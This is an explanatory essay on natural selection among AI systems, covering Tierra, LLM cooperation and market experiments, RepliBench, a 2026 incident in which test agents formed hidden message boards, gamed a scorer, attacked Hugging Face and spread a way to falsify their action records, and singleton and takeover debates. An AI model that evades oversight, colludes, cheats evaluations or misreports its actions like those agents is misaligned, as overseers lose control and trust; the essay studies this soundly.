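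The later stages took longer. Some programs of 79 instructions became resistant to parasites, and then parasites of 51 instructions evolved that could overcome this resistance. "Hyper-parasites" evolved next. When a parasite used a hyper-parasite's copying code, it copied the hyper-parasite instead of itself. The hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction.

The remaining programs were closely related, and some evolved so that they could reproduce only next to others like themselves. Cheating programs just 27 instructions long then occupied the space between these cooperating neighbours and took over the processor whenever one neighbour passed control to the next. The sequence took about a billion executed instructions, or some 3,000 generations by the same rough estimate.

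Nobody selected for parasites or cheats, but Ray still influenced what evolved through the way he shared out processor time. He could make the number of instructions a program ran in each turn proportional to

(length of program)^k

When k is 1, a program that is twice as long runs twice as many instructions, so length alone gives no advantage. When k is 0, every program runs the same number of instructions, so a 40-instruction program can copy itself about twice as often as an 80-instruction one. Settings that favoured small programs produced many small parasites. When Ray favoured large programs, those in one run grew to more than 23,000 instructions. People can therefore affect the direction of evolution without choosing which individuals to copy.

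Selection in Tierra also produced a useful technique that human programmers use, called "unrolling the loop". In one run of 15 billion instructions, a program evolved that copied three times in each pass through its copying loop, so it spent less time checking whether it had finished.

### Generosity among language-model agents

Experiments with language models often leave the model unchanged and let a piece of text evolve. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) used this method in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* to study whether agents would become more generous over ten generations.

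Twelve agents each began with 10 units of a resource. In each of twelve rounds, half of the agents were donors, and each donor could give some of its units to a partner, who received twice as many. If nobody gave anything, everyone would finish with 10 units. If every donor gave everything, the average would be 15 after the first round and would double in each of the other eleven, reaching

15 × 2¹¹ = 30,720

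A donor could always keep more for itself by giving nothing, and it never met the same partner twice. Generosity could still benefit a donor through its reputation, because donors saw how their partners had recently treated others.

After each game, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores, and each wrote its own modified strategy. The new agents inherited only the text of strategies. The researchers decided that wealth would determine survival, but an agent's wealth depended partly on how the other agents treated it.

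Each population used a single model, and the results differed sharply between models. In a second version of the game, donors could also punish a partner by giving up some of their own units to take away some of the partner's.

| Model | Cooperation over ten generations | Average change in share donated per generation, best run | Encounters with punishment, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Developed in three of five runs | +4.35% | 0.06% |
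| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Rose in several runs, then collapsed | +1.23% | 14.29% |
| GPT-4o | Declined slightly in all five runs | −1.65% | 1.65% |

The option to punish seemed to make Claude agents somewhat richer. Gemini agents used it so often that they became much poorer.

Small differences at the start may also have mattered. In the three successful Claude runs, agents in the first generation gave away 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources on average. In the two unsuccessful runs, they gave away 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation cannot develop if initial giving is below some threshold, but five runs are too few to establish this.

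It is also unclear how much of the change came from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. That difference belongs in the second term of the Price equation because it arises when new agents write their strategies, not from which agents survive. If selection favored generosity, survivors would have given more than eliminated agents. They did so in six generations of the best Claude run but only two of the best GPT-4o run. Vallinder and Hughes say a further experiment would be needed to settle the question.

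The models had a smaller role in a study by Willis and colleagues (2025), *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, where they wrote complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players do well if both cooperate, but each is tempted to exploit the other. The researchers asked for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, then simulated populations in which successful strategies became more common. Again, whether aggressive or cooperative strategies did better depended on which model wrote them.

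### A market that made agents worse at arithmetic

Vallinder and Hughes told their agents that the best half would survive, so the agents could plan for it. The agents in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) could not plan for selection, because they never learned how the market paid them, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds.

Each population contained 20 agents that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. For 25 rounds, they solved problems that involved multiplying five-digit numbers. When an agent ran out of money, the researchers replaced it by picking one of the five most profitable agents and having the same model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation".

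In two markets, agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In the first, they paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the second, they paid 1 unit for each token, or fragment of text, they wrote. A third population had no money, and the researchers replaced two agents at random in each round.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Share of final population descended from the leading founder |
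|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 47% |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 93% |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 32% |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market, even though the market did not penalise it. Agents that wrote less stayed solvent for longer, but they left out the working that helped them reach the right answer. Their prompts came to include instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". The market selected for short answers, and errors spread with them, much as flattery spreads in the earlier example when customers copy the AIs that write the best code.

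Selection did not make the typical agent in this market profitable. The average agent lost about 209 units a round at the start and, at 160 tokens per answer, was still losing 60 at the end. The agents that left successors were often going bankrupt too, but more slowly than the rest.

An experiment like this needs a comparison without selection. In the population with random replacement, accuracy rose by 29 points, although the change was not statistically significant. The model may tend to make prompts more elaborate whenever it rewrites them, which could account for some of the 57-point rise in the market with fines. Rewriting probably accounts for less than 29 points of that rise, because that market replaced only 0.74 agents per round. It cannot explain the fall in accuracy under token charges, since accuracy rose without selection.

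Pilgrim and colleagues compare the agents that gave cheap, useless answers to the selfish AIs that Hendrycks predicts. Boudry would presumably call them domesticated, because people chose the payment rule. Both descriptions fit, but the result weakens one reassurance that domestication seems to offer, because people controlled what the market rewarded and still got a trait no customer would want. Real customers would probably notice if nine answers in ten were wrong, but Pilgrim and colleagues point out that nobody checks the answers in some kinds of work.

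Their paper also describes harmful changes in agents' behaviour that did not involve selection, because no agents left more copies than others. Ying and colleagues (2026) had agents bid for contracts and revise their own instructions, and the agents began to misrepresent their abilities. Tian (2026) found that advice from a language model could lead two agents to coordinate their prices.

Only text evolved in the experiments by Vallinder and Hughes and by Pilgrim and colleagues. A new prompt can lead a model to use or neglect an ability it already has, such as showing its working, but it does not change the model's weights. The results therefore depend heavily on the model, and Pilgrim and colleagues tested only one. Vallinder and Hughes tested three, all from 2024, so newer models might behave differently in the same game.

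### Whether AI systems can copy themselves

In the language-model experiments, the researchers' software created every new agent. For selection to continue without a breeder, AI systems would have to start new copies themselves, as Tierra's programs did.

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of the abilities an AI would need to replicate itself. It would have to obtain money or computing power, get hold of its own weights, start running on other machines and remain there. The models tested could do many of these things in simplified settings, but they had difficulty passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. The Institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, though they were improving quickly. Those models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do. The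 experiments that Müller and colleagues cited against Boudry, in which AI systems did copy themselves, also suggest that AI systems have since become more capable of self-replication.

Selection would also need the copies to differ. The LessWrong post *Adaptive agentic worms are here* suggests that agents could use stolen computing power to steal more, and that a future breakthrough could let them keep learning as they spread, which could create those differences. If the copies inherited what earlier agents had learned, all of Lewontin's conditions could hold.

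### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing formed a large group outside its control. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Many had exercises that an error had made impossible, and they began looking for ways to cheat.

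METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the exercises' automatic scorer worked. These counts are approximate because METR had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis.

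About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls a prototype "not intended for release". The rest seem to have run on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents with the same weights still had different exercises, budgets and findings.

METR's timeline does not show that these differences affected which agents were copied. OpenAI launched the agents in batches for its own experiments, including further batches on 10 and 11 July. In the timeline, no agent was copied because it had found a way into Hugging Face. A newly launched agent could read the message board, but it did not start with the memories of a successful predecessor.

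The attack nevertheless spread quickly. Once one agent had shown that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Agents that were already running switched to the attack, and new arrivals joined them. Hundreds of agents became dangerous within a few days by coordinating, without needing to evolve. This would have been selection if the attackers had multiplied faster than the other agents. But in the Price equation, each agent that switched counts as its own single successor, so fitness was equal and the change falls entirely in the second term.

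Many agents also stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR suspects that some outside process killed them, but does not know why. If the process stopped them regardless of their behaviour, their loss was drift, as in the earlier example of the data-centre fire. If someone stopped them because of the attack, their loss was a cull, which Godfrey-Smith would treat as only a fragment of natural selection.

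Some agents took risks resembling the sacrifices Shulman predicted among copies. Agents near the end of their budgets volunteered for experiments that could ruin their chances of passing, because the results would help the others. Shulman's explanation requires selection among many groups over many rounds, but these agents were mainly in one group over a few days. Training could be a simpler explanation. One researcher told METR that it had included some collaboration with other agents, though METR did not investigate whether this was the cause.

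The agents did not reproduce, but they copied techniques from one another. On 9 July one agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and told others how to use its mailbox. The practice then spread. One agent copied it after reasoning that a mailbox would contain fewer messages to read than the crowded main board. A method for falsifying the record of an agent's own actions also spread, to about 7% of the agents METR studied.

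This comes closer to meeting Lewontin's conditions, because techniques varied and agents copied some more than others. The evidence for selection is still weak. The first mailbox may have failed because of how it worked, or because nobody happened to notice it. If selection acted, it acted on techniques, as it may have when the two SelfSearch agents adopted each other's tools. Techniques could also outlast the agents that invented them. A later group found the board and adopted the first group's system for signing messages, which let agents prove who had written each message.

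Agents also made message boards without this kind of copying. OpenAI replaced the shared store on 6 July, which it says erased all the earlier messages. Two days later, new agents created two boards within about five hours, and the agent that started the second did not know about the first. Most of these agents had the same weights and many faced the same problem, which could explain why they found the same solution.

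Selection may have played a part earlier, during training. OpenAI's agents had been making unauthorised message boards in training since May. If agents that used the boards earned higher rewards, training would have strengthened the habit. That would be selection only in the broad sense that applies to patterns inside one model. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose.

Redwood Research warns that coordination among agents could also produce "memetic diseases that propagate into future models". This could happen, for example, if developers trained a new model on text that earlier agents wrote. The new model might then inherit those agents' techniques, even though none of them had copied itself.

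After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the internal model and restricted access to it. Here people selected against a model that had misbehaved, as Boudry would expect. But GPT-5.6 Sol remained in public use, and METR notes that other companies' agents have also made unauthorised message boards, so removing one model did not end the behaviour.

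## Whether a single controlling power can stop selection

OpenAI could deactivate its own model after the Hugging Face attack, but it had no authority over other companies' agents. Anyone who tries to control selection has the same problem, because rivals who do not restrain their AIs may outgrow those who do. In 2004 Bostrom concluded that only a singleton, a single controlling power without rivals, could solve this problem.

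### What competition could remove

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom argues that evolution's past progress is weak evidence that it will keep leading somewhere good. Even if life had died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, anyone able to ask where evolution leads would be living on one of the remaining planets, with a long history of progress behind them.

He imagines two futures in which intelligence keeps increasing while everything we value disappears. Both involve "uploads", software copies of human brains like the emulations in Shulman's argument. In the first, engineers learn to separate mental abilities into modules that uploads can buy and sell. An upload might hire a module to do its arithmetic, then one to put its thoughts into words, and finally one to run its personal life. Some uploads might keep doing these things themselves, as some people grow their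 own vegetables, but more efficient uploads would gradually replace them.

Bostrom does not mind if machines replace biological people, but he worries that these collections of modules might not be conscious. A society could then be rich and technologically advanced with nobody in it to benefit. In his second future, the workers are conscious, but the fittest of them do nothing except repetitive work, and friendship, humour and art die out.

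Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, applies the same reasoning to AIs that did not begin as people. He compares them to "Spiegelman's monsters", strands of RNA that lost most of their genes in a test tube because shorter strands copied faster. AIs that do not have to respect human life and property might likewise outcompete those that protect people.

People have danced and told jokes throughout their evolution, which may suggest that these habits are useful. Bostrom considers the theory that they are signals, like a peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can grow. He doubts that signaling would preserve these habits among uploads. Many such displays help animals attract mates, which uploads would not need. An upload could also hire an auditor to inspect its mind and certify its abilities.

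He also argues that present-day people are a poor guide to what selection favours. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, but few men do. Humans also reproduce slowly, which has let the economy grow faster than the population. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly. Even if they colonised space at the speed of light, their territory would grow only eightfold between the tenth year and the twentieth, while a population that doubled every year would grow about a thousandfold in that time. Unless something limited copying, average income would fall until most uploads could not afford to make more copies.

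### Falling behind without dying out

Bostrom calls agents that keep their consciousness and their interests "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for a flourishing life. He contrasts them with agents that put everything into fitness. He says the eudaemonic agents could lose either by running out of resources and dying, or by surviving with an ever smaller share of the world's wealth.

Suppose each type begins with half of all resources. The fitness-maximisers reinvest everything and grow by 10% a year. The eudaemonic agents spend a fifth of their returns on things they enjoy, so they grow by 8%. After a century the eudaemonic agents have about 2,200 times the resources they started with, but their share of the total has fallen from 50% to 14%. After five centuries it is about 0.01%.

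Bostrom regards even this milder outcome as a disaster because the fitness-maximisers would use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. He also doubts that the eudaemonic agents could defend their property indefinitely against such powerful neighbours. But his two outcomes differ a great deal for anyone whose main concern is human survival. A small country can remain free and prosperous while its share of the world economy shrinks, if larger countries leave it alone.

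### Why a local power would not be enough

Bostrom considers two remedies. One is to prevent fitness-maximisers from arising. Exact copying could eliminate random mutations, but new types could also appear when agents learn, grow or combine modules in new ways. Preventing all of this might require a completely static society. Prevention would also come too late if some people already wanted to copy themselves as often as possible.

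The other remedy is to change what makes agents fit. A government could tax outsourcing instead of banning it, and subsidise eudaemonic agents. In the example above, a 20% tax on the fitness-maximisers' returns would reduce their growth to 8%. Both types would then grow at the same rate, so the covariance between fitness and type in the Price equation would be zero.

A power that taxes fitness-maximisers falls behind neighbours that don't. If a neighbouring power is full of untaxed fitness-maximisers, it grows by 10% a year and after a century has grown about six times as much. *The Future of Human Evolution* therefore concludes that selection would reappear at the level of the powers themselves. A power that foresaw this might abandon its tax before anyone overtook it. A singleton could keep the tax because no rival could exploit it.

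Bostrom does not think private generosity could replace the tax. A million people might each want eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future, but each could reasonably decide that their own donation would make no difference. He also considers a war between shifting alliances. If advanced agents could permanently commit themselves to an alliance, the eudaemonic members of the winning side might be safe for good. But that alliance would itself be a singleton, and creating it would have required a war.

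The argument assumes that competition would favour joyless or unconscious agents, and Bostrom says there is no strong reason either to believe or to deny this. If contented minds did better work, selection would favour them and the tax would be unnecessary.

### The discussion on SL4

Members of SL4 discussed the paper in the autumn of 2004. Jeff Medina doubted that competition would remove conscious experience, since blind people are no fitter than people who can see. Michael Wilson, who was interested in building a Friendly AI, disagreed. He believed that human-like experience depends on our poor access to our own minds, and that a perfectly rational agent with full access would always achieve its goals more efficiently. Nobody could test this in 2004, and Medina's comparison does not settle the matter, because blindness removes information as well as experience.

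Another member, Sebastian Hagen, argued that efficiency might not matter. He thought two civilisations would be very unlikely to develop superintelligence at the same time, so the first would have a large enough lead to favour eudaemonic agents even if they were less efficient. Wilson answered that Bostrom feared competition between agents within one civilisation. He thought this competition would continue even under a "Sysop", a superintelligence that prevents minds from harming one another, unless the Sysop kept conscious and unconscious minds apart. Without violence, the more efficient minds could still earn more and make more copies of themselves.

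Hagen also said that one of the first things he might do after uploading was turn himself into an all-work-and-no-fun mind. This supports Bostrom's claim that fitness-maximisers need not arise by mutation, because some people would choose to become them. Hagen worried that Bostrom's policy would make such minds less efficient. Wilson replied that if someone had already dealt with the competition, inefficiency would only make things take longer.

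### What competitors would want

Hanson was more interested in what a competitive future would be like. In *Evolved Preferences*, Hanson (1997) asked the Extropians list whether our descendants would share our values or whether evolution would change them. He returned to the question in 2008 during a long debate with Yudkowsky. His Overcoming Bias post *Evolved Desires* describes two broad possibilities: either a singleton chooses how everything goes, or conflicting powers each choose how to perpetuate themselves. In the second case, Hanson argues, we can use selection to predict what future creatures will want, which is otherwise very hard to forecast.

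He predicts that creatures that copy themselves exactly would be more patient than those that reproduce sexually. A sexually reproducing parent shares half of its genes with each child, and is too old to reproduce by the time the next generation grows up. Selection therefore favours parents that value resources a generation from now half as much as resources today, which is a discount of nearly 3% a year if a generation lasts 25 years. A creature that copies itself exactly has no such reason to prefer the present, so it could do better at anything that requires long-term investment.

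He also predicts which risks competitors would take. In an example Wei Dai gave in the comments, a creature can play safe in each period and leave 100 offspring, or gamble on an equal chance of leaving 1 or 1,000. All creatures that gamble in the same period get the same result.

Gambling gives about 500 offspring on average, but a lineage that always gambles will almost certainly fall behind. After ten periods, a cautious lineage that began with one member has 10²⁰. A gambling lineage with five good periods and five bad ones has 10¹⁵. It needs at least seven good periods to get ahead, which happens about 17% of the time, and over 3,000 periods its chance is practically zero. The strategy that wins in the long run maximises the average of

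log r

where r is the factor by which the lineage grows in one period. With logarithms to base 10, playing safe scores 2 and gambling scores 1.5.

The answer changes if each creature's gamble succeeds or fails independently. A large lineage of gamblers then averages close to 500 offspring per member every time and overtakes the cautious lineage. Overcoming Bias therefore predicts creatures that are terrified of a global catastrophe, mildly concerned about car accidents and indifferent to contests between members of their own lineage.

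Hanson went further and claimed that creatures with a wide range of long-term aims would all act on this logarithmic rule. Dai's example counts against this claim. A creature that wanted the highest expected number of descendants would gamble every time, even though it would almost certainly end up with fewer. Dai concluded that selection favours certain strategies rather than certain preferences. Yudkowsky similarly pointed out that if two creatures want different things but make the same choices, selection cannot favour one over the other. Hanson's method therefore seems a better guide to what successful competitors would do than to what they would want.

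Shulman objected that evolved competitors might go to war, risking mutual destruction to control the solar system before anyone could leave it. He thought they would care about their final share of the resources within reach, and would value a 1% chance of taking everything as highly as a guaranteed 1%. Competitors following the logarithmic rule would refuse that gamble, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and no prize could make up for a 99% chance of extinction. Hanson added that a lineage could rarely know that a battle was its last, and that evolution could not have prepared it for one. Shulman replied that an intelligent creature could recognise a new situation and change its behaviour without waiting to evolve. If Shulman was right, competition might produce a singleton by conquest.

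### Why Yudkowsky found the prediction less important

Yudkowsky still expected one AI to leave its rivals far behind. Selection among rivals would then have little chance to influence the future, which would depend on whatever goals that AI happened to have.

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky describes three ways technology might develop. If progress is smooth, nobody can take over, even if competitors keep their discoveries secret. If progress is steeper, a secretive competitor could pull ahead, but sharing discoveries would prevent this. If progress contains cliffs, a single discovery could let one competitor take over, even if everyone had shared all their discoveries until then. Yudkowsky thought AI belonged in the third group. He expected an AI indifferent to people to take over because it would gain more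 that way than by trading with them, say 1,000 units rather than 10.

He also found a future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent", because rivals would spend vast resources defending themselves or racing to seize new territory, and nobody could stop a sadist from tormenting simulated minds in a remote star system. If no AI pulled ahead, he would want uploads to establish a kind of constitutional operating system, ultimately controlled by a majority of voters.

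Hanson accepted that people might want a singleton if they could choose which kind they got, but he was wary of the total war it might take to create one. A group that planned to build an AI that would take over the world seemed to him to be declaring war on everyone else. He also warned that describing a technology as winner-take-all could lead others to treat it that way.

### Keeping selection under control

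In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says a singleton must have a highest authority that can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the main features of its territory. A world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could qualify, and so could a moral code if enough people followed it and favoured others who did. A lone AI is not automatically a singleton, because it may be unable to stop someone from building a second one.

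A singleton could contain many independent agents, and it might even use evolutionary algorithms to increase their diversity. Selection would continue among these agents, but the singleton would decide what makes them fit, as a breeder does. To keep that control, it would have to notice unauthorised copying before the copies could resist it. If the singleton were itself an AI, it would also have to control any selection among its own parts.

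A single controlling power would also need to protect its own goals, which could drift as it learned or rewrote itself. Selection would not cause that drift, because the power would have no rivals, but nothing would correct it either. A power with rivals might lose ground to them if it adopted ruinous goals, whereas one without rivals would keep both its new goals and its authority.

*The Future of Human Evolution* suggests a "safety pact" in which a mind that modifies itself first makes a copy and gives the copy authority to reverse the change within a certain time. This protects against a sudden mistake, but many small changes could still add up to one that the original mind would have rejected, unless the copy compares each new version with the first. The copy would also have to understand a mind that might by then be far more capable than itself.

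Distance makes control harder. If a colony 1,000 light years away began to copy itself without permission, the singleton would not hear about it for 1,000 years, and its response would take at least as long to arrive. Bostrom proposes sending out only colonists with a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws. One law would require them to pass this desire on to any colonists they created. Another would require stricter checks as technology improved, so that the chance of disloyalty in each new colony approached zero. The singleton could postpone colonisation until it could do this.

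The chance that a new colony is disloyal has to fall quickly enough to keep the expected total of disloyal colonies low. Suppose the number of new colonies doubles each generation, starting with one that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being disloyal. If better checks halve that chance each generation, the expected number of disloyal colonies stays at 0.001 per generation, which adds up to about one over a thousand generations. If the checks cut the chance to a quarter each generation, the expected total never exceeds 0.002. In practice, colonies could not keep doubling, because even at the speed of light their territory grows only with the cube of time. The checks could therefore eventually improve more slowly.

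Even if its colonies stayed loyal, a singleton could face rivals it did not create. Bostrom says a world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach of Earth. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson similarly says that any plan to keep our values fixed could work only until we met "grabby aliens", his term for civilisations that expand rapidly and take over the space around them. Selection would then resume among civilisations.

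### The cost of having no rivals

The main danger, which Bostrom himself discusses in *What is a Singleton?*, is that if a singleton goes wrong, the whole civilisation goes wrong, because "[a]ll the eggs are in one basket". An ordinary state can become oppressive or adopt a ruinous economic system, but its people may escape, other states may intervene or overtake it, and reformers can copy more successful societies. Surveillance and mind control could also make a singleton's rule permanent. A good singleton might preserve different societies within its borders as a safeguard, but a bad one would have no reason to.

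Suppose any government has a one-in-ten chance of becoming permanently oppressive. On average, a tenth of humanity would end up under such a government, whether there were ten independent states or one singleton. But the chance that everyone would is one in ten with a singleton and one in ten billion with ten states. Hanson expects evolved creatures to fear this kind of shared risk most. The ten states have less of an advantage if the same pressures could corrupt them all, or if rivalry between them could lead to a war that kills everyone.

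Hanson also thinks a civilisation that kept its values fixed would risk "rot". The universe would keep changing while the civilisation's government held on to old values, so the civilisation would have less influence than it could have had. His objection applies most strongly to a singleton that tries to stop all change. Bostrom's singleton could allow experiments and intervene only when an experiment threatened its constitution, though it would still have to judge correctly which experiments were threats.

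### If nobody is in control

Bostrom compares a singleton with a world of many powers, but assumes that someone makes the decisions in both. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their economies, cultures and governments without any AI seizing power. These institutions serve us partly because they need us as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AIs take over these roles, institutions lose a reason to respond to human needs. The paper compares the result to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens' consent.

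Competition would push countries, as well as the companies that Hendrycks described, in this direction, even if the AIs themselves did not want power. This would happen partly through selection among companies and states and partly through deliberate imitation. Voters might object, but by then AI could influence both the news they read and how much the government needs their support.

This weakens the argument, also made in Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, that AI is still domesticated. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people might keep deciding which AIs to release but have less and less real choice, because refusing the more competitive system would put them at too great a disadvantage. They don't show how quickly this would happen or whether governments would respond in time.

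A single controlling power would remove the pressure from rival states, but it might not solve the problem. A world government that relied on AIs for its income and policing would have little need of its citizens, and no rival state would offer them anything better.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, expects competition to shape the AIs more directly. Noema reports his view that competing superintelligences will undergo survival of the fittest, and that the one that obtains the most resources will become the smartest. In June 2026 he compared AI companies to the warring bands of chimpanzees in our evolutionary past, which he thinks left people loyal to their own group and cruel to others. According to Fortune (2026), he said the race to build the smartest AI would lead to "things that aren't nice beings towards us".

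Hinton's comparison with chimpanzees doesn't show that competition among AIs would reward hostility. Bands of chimpanzees fought one another, so hostility to outsiders could help a band survive, but AI companies compete for customers, who may prefer a friendly product. His conclusion follows more easily if the AIs themselves compete for resources, or if armies choose them for their success in fighting.

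### Agreements among many powers

MIT Sloan quotes Hinton as saying that companies such as Google and Microsoft, and countries such as the United States and China, will inevitably compete to develop AI. But he finds some hope in the fact that an AI takeover would be bad for all of them. Rivals that share this risk could sign a treaty without giving up their independence.

A treaty might forbid AIs from starting copies of themselves without a person's approval, but leave its members free to compete in every other way. Boudry's proposed ban on releasing self-replicating agents could take this form. To deter violations, the treaty must make a violator expect to lose more than it gains. If inspectors have a 30% chance of catching a violation and the violator keeps its gain either way, the penalty must exceed 3.3 times the gain. Members that value the future highly may also comply because they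 want the treaty to last.

Unlike a singleton, a treaty depends on powers that could leave it. How much this matters depends on which of Yudkowsky's three kinds of progress occurs. If progress is smooth, a member that withdraws gains only a small lead, and the others have time to respond. If there is a cliff, a member could withdraw just before reaching it and take over. A treaty strong enough to prevent that, with inspections no member could refuse, would nearly be a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, at least in its control over AI.

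A narrower treaty could still prevent AIs from evolving without human control, if inspectors can detect unapproved copying. It would do much less to prevent the futures that Bostrom and Kulveit's group describe, because a company could obey it and still replace its entire workforce with approved copies of AIs.

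## What selection implies for the independence of goals and capability

Bostrom wanted a singleton because he feared that competition would leave only agents that care about growth. Eight years later, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. These claims can seem to conflict, because if competition removes every goal that slows growth, an advanced AI that only wants to count grains of sand should not last long. Some critics conclude that natural selection refutes the orthogonality thesis.

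### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. The same skill can serve any end. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* illustrates this with an alien who pays us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. An AI that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way without the payment.

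Discovering moral truths might not change what a very intelligent AI wants, though a critic might argue that it would. The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs cannot motivate anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, an AI could learn every moral truth and still want only paperclips. Bostrom does not rely on Hume, because even if moral truths motivate everyone who fully understands them, an AI might plan very well and lack the ability to understand them. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning around this preference, for example by moving his dental appointments to Tuesdays.

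Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of goals and intelligence are possible, not how likely each one is or how easy it is to build. Bostrom thinks it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that values only the digits of pi than one that values human welfare.

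Arbital distinguishes weak and strong forms of the orthogonality thesis. The weak form says that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. The strong form adds that building such an agent is no harder than pursuing the goal itself. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for moving from the theoretical possibility to the much bolder claim that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation in practice. It argues that this exaggerates the chance of hostile AI.

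### Berglas's paperclip makers

Anthony Berglas, in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, imagines several superintelligent AIs that all make paperclips. A programming error or a random event removes this goal from one of them, which then works only to survive. Because it puts no resources into paperclips, it becomes better at surviving than the others and eventually displaces them. Berglas compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point, since the pencil may stay up for a long time but will not stand up again once it falls.

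He concludes that every agent's only ultimate goal is to exist. An apple tree makes apples because people look after trees that do. The chess computer Deep Blue played well because its makers would have switched it off if it had played badly.

An agent's goal can differ from the reason the agent still exists. One reader pointed out that Deep Blue had no goal of existing in the ordinary sense. Another mentioned people who choose celibacy or give their lives for strangers. Natural selection produced these people too, so it can produce creatures that want things other than survival and reproduction.

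The argument is stronger without the claim about one ultimate goal. A reader suggested that artificial agents might come to value survival and reproduction if selection has plenty of time to act and nothing else interferes. This version requires a population of AIs that pass on their goals, and some goals must hinder survival and reproduction more than others. Berglas accepts that natural selection would not apply to a single AI without competition, but he doubts that such an AI would remain stable, because any part that improved itself would come to dominate the rest. Whether a part can do this depends on what controls copying inside the AI.

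Several readers also objected that a paperclip maker would protect its goal by checking itself for errors and destroying competitors while they were still weak, because both would lead to more paperclips in the long run. One added that the values of an AI without such protection would keep changing until they happened to include a wish to stop changing. This resembles the self-editing AI that eventually becomes hard to edit. If this reader is right, the AIs that last will tend to have stable goals, but those goals could be almost anything.

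Others replied that protecting a goal takes resources, and that an AI may have to change its values to survive in a changing world. Preventing accidental changes seems to take few resources, since keeping three copies of the goal and going with the majority can correct nearly all independent copying errors. Protecting a goal from changes in the AI's understanding of the world is harder, because learning normally causes those changes.

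### Land's argument that means become ends

The philosopher Nick Land's more ambitious objection begins with the "basic AI drives" that the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro described in 2008, such as self-preservation, efficiency and acquiring resources. Omohundro thought that almost any advanced AI would pursue these as means to its goals. Land argues that they are the only real purposes. Malcolm Pollack (2017), in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, quotes Land's reason: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake, and hypertrophy is excessive growth. Our taste for sugar fits this description. It helped our ancestors get enough energy, but people now enjoy sweetness even when they have eaten too much.

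Land considers intelligence the most important means because it improves all the others. To him, an AI that values anything above becoming more intelligent limits its own thinking. Jessica Taylor's *Book review xenosystems* reports his view that the alternative to putting intelligence first (the "Will-to-Think") is intentional stupidity, which would probably lose a fight. Land imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would greatly increase his intelligence but might change his values in ways he could not foresee without taking it. If Gandhi refuses, he keeps his values but may have to compete with minds that accepted.

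*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) develops Land's argument. It grants that a highly intelligent paperclip maker could exist, and that a superintelligence might be indifferent to human beings. But it denies "empirical orthogonality", the claim that a goal as trivial as making paperclips would plausibly survive realistic training, self-modification and competition.

One of its reasons is that a paperclip goal uses computing power. "Paperclip" is a human concept, and an AI whose understanding of physics keeps changing has to keep working out which arrangements of matter count as paperclips. An AI that directly pursues greater capability avoids this work, so it may outcompete a similarly capable rival. Another reason is that intelligence helps in every environment, unlike a claw or a shell. The essay also points out that human goals have broadened as our abilities have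 grown, from exploring the next valley to mapping radiation from the early universe.

These examples support Land's account of where values come from better than his prediction of where they will end up. Exaggerated instrumental values have led people to love sweets, dancing, gossip and mathematics, but have not led most people to value intelligence above everything else.

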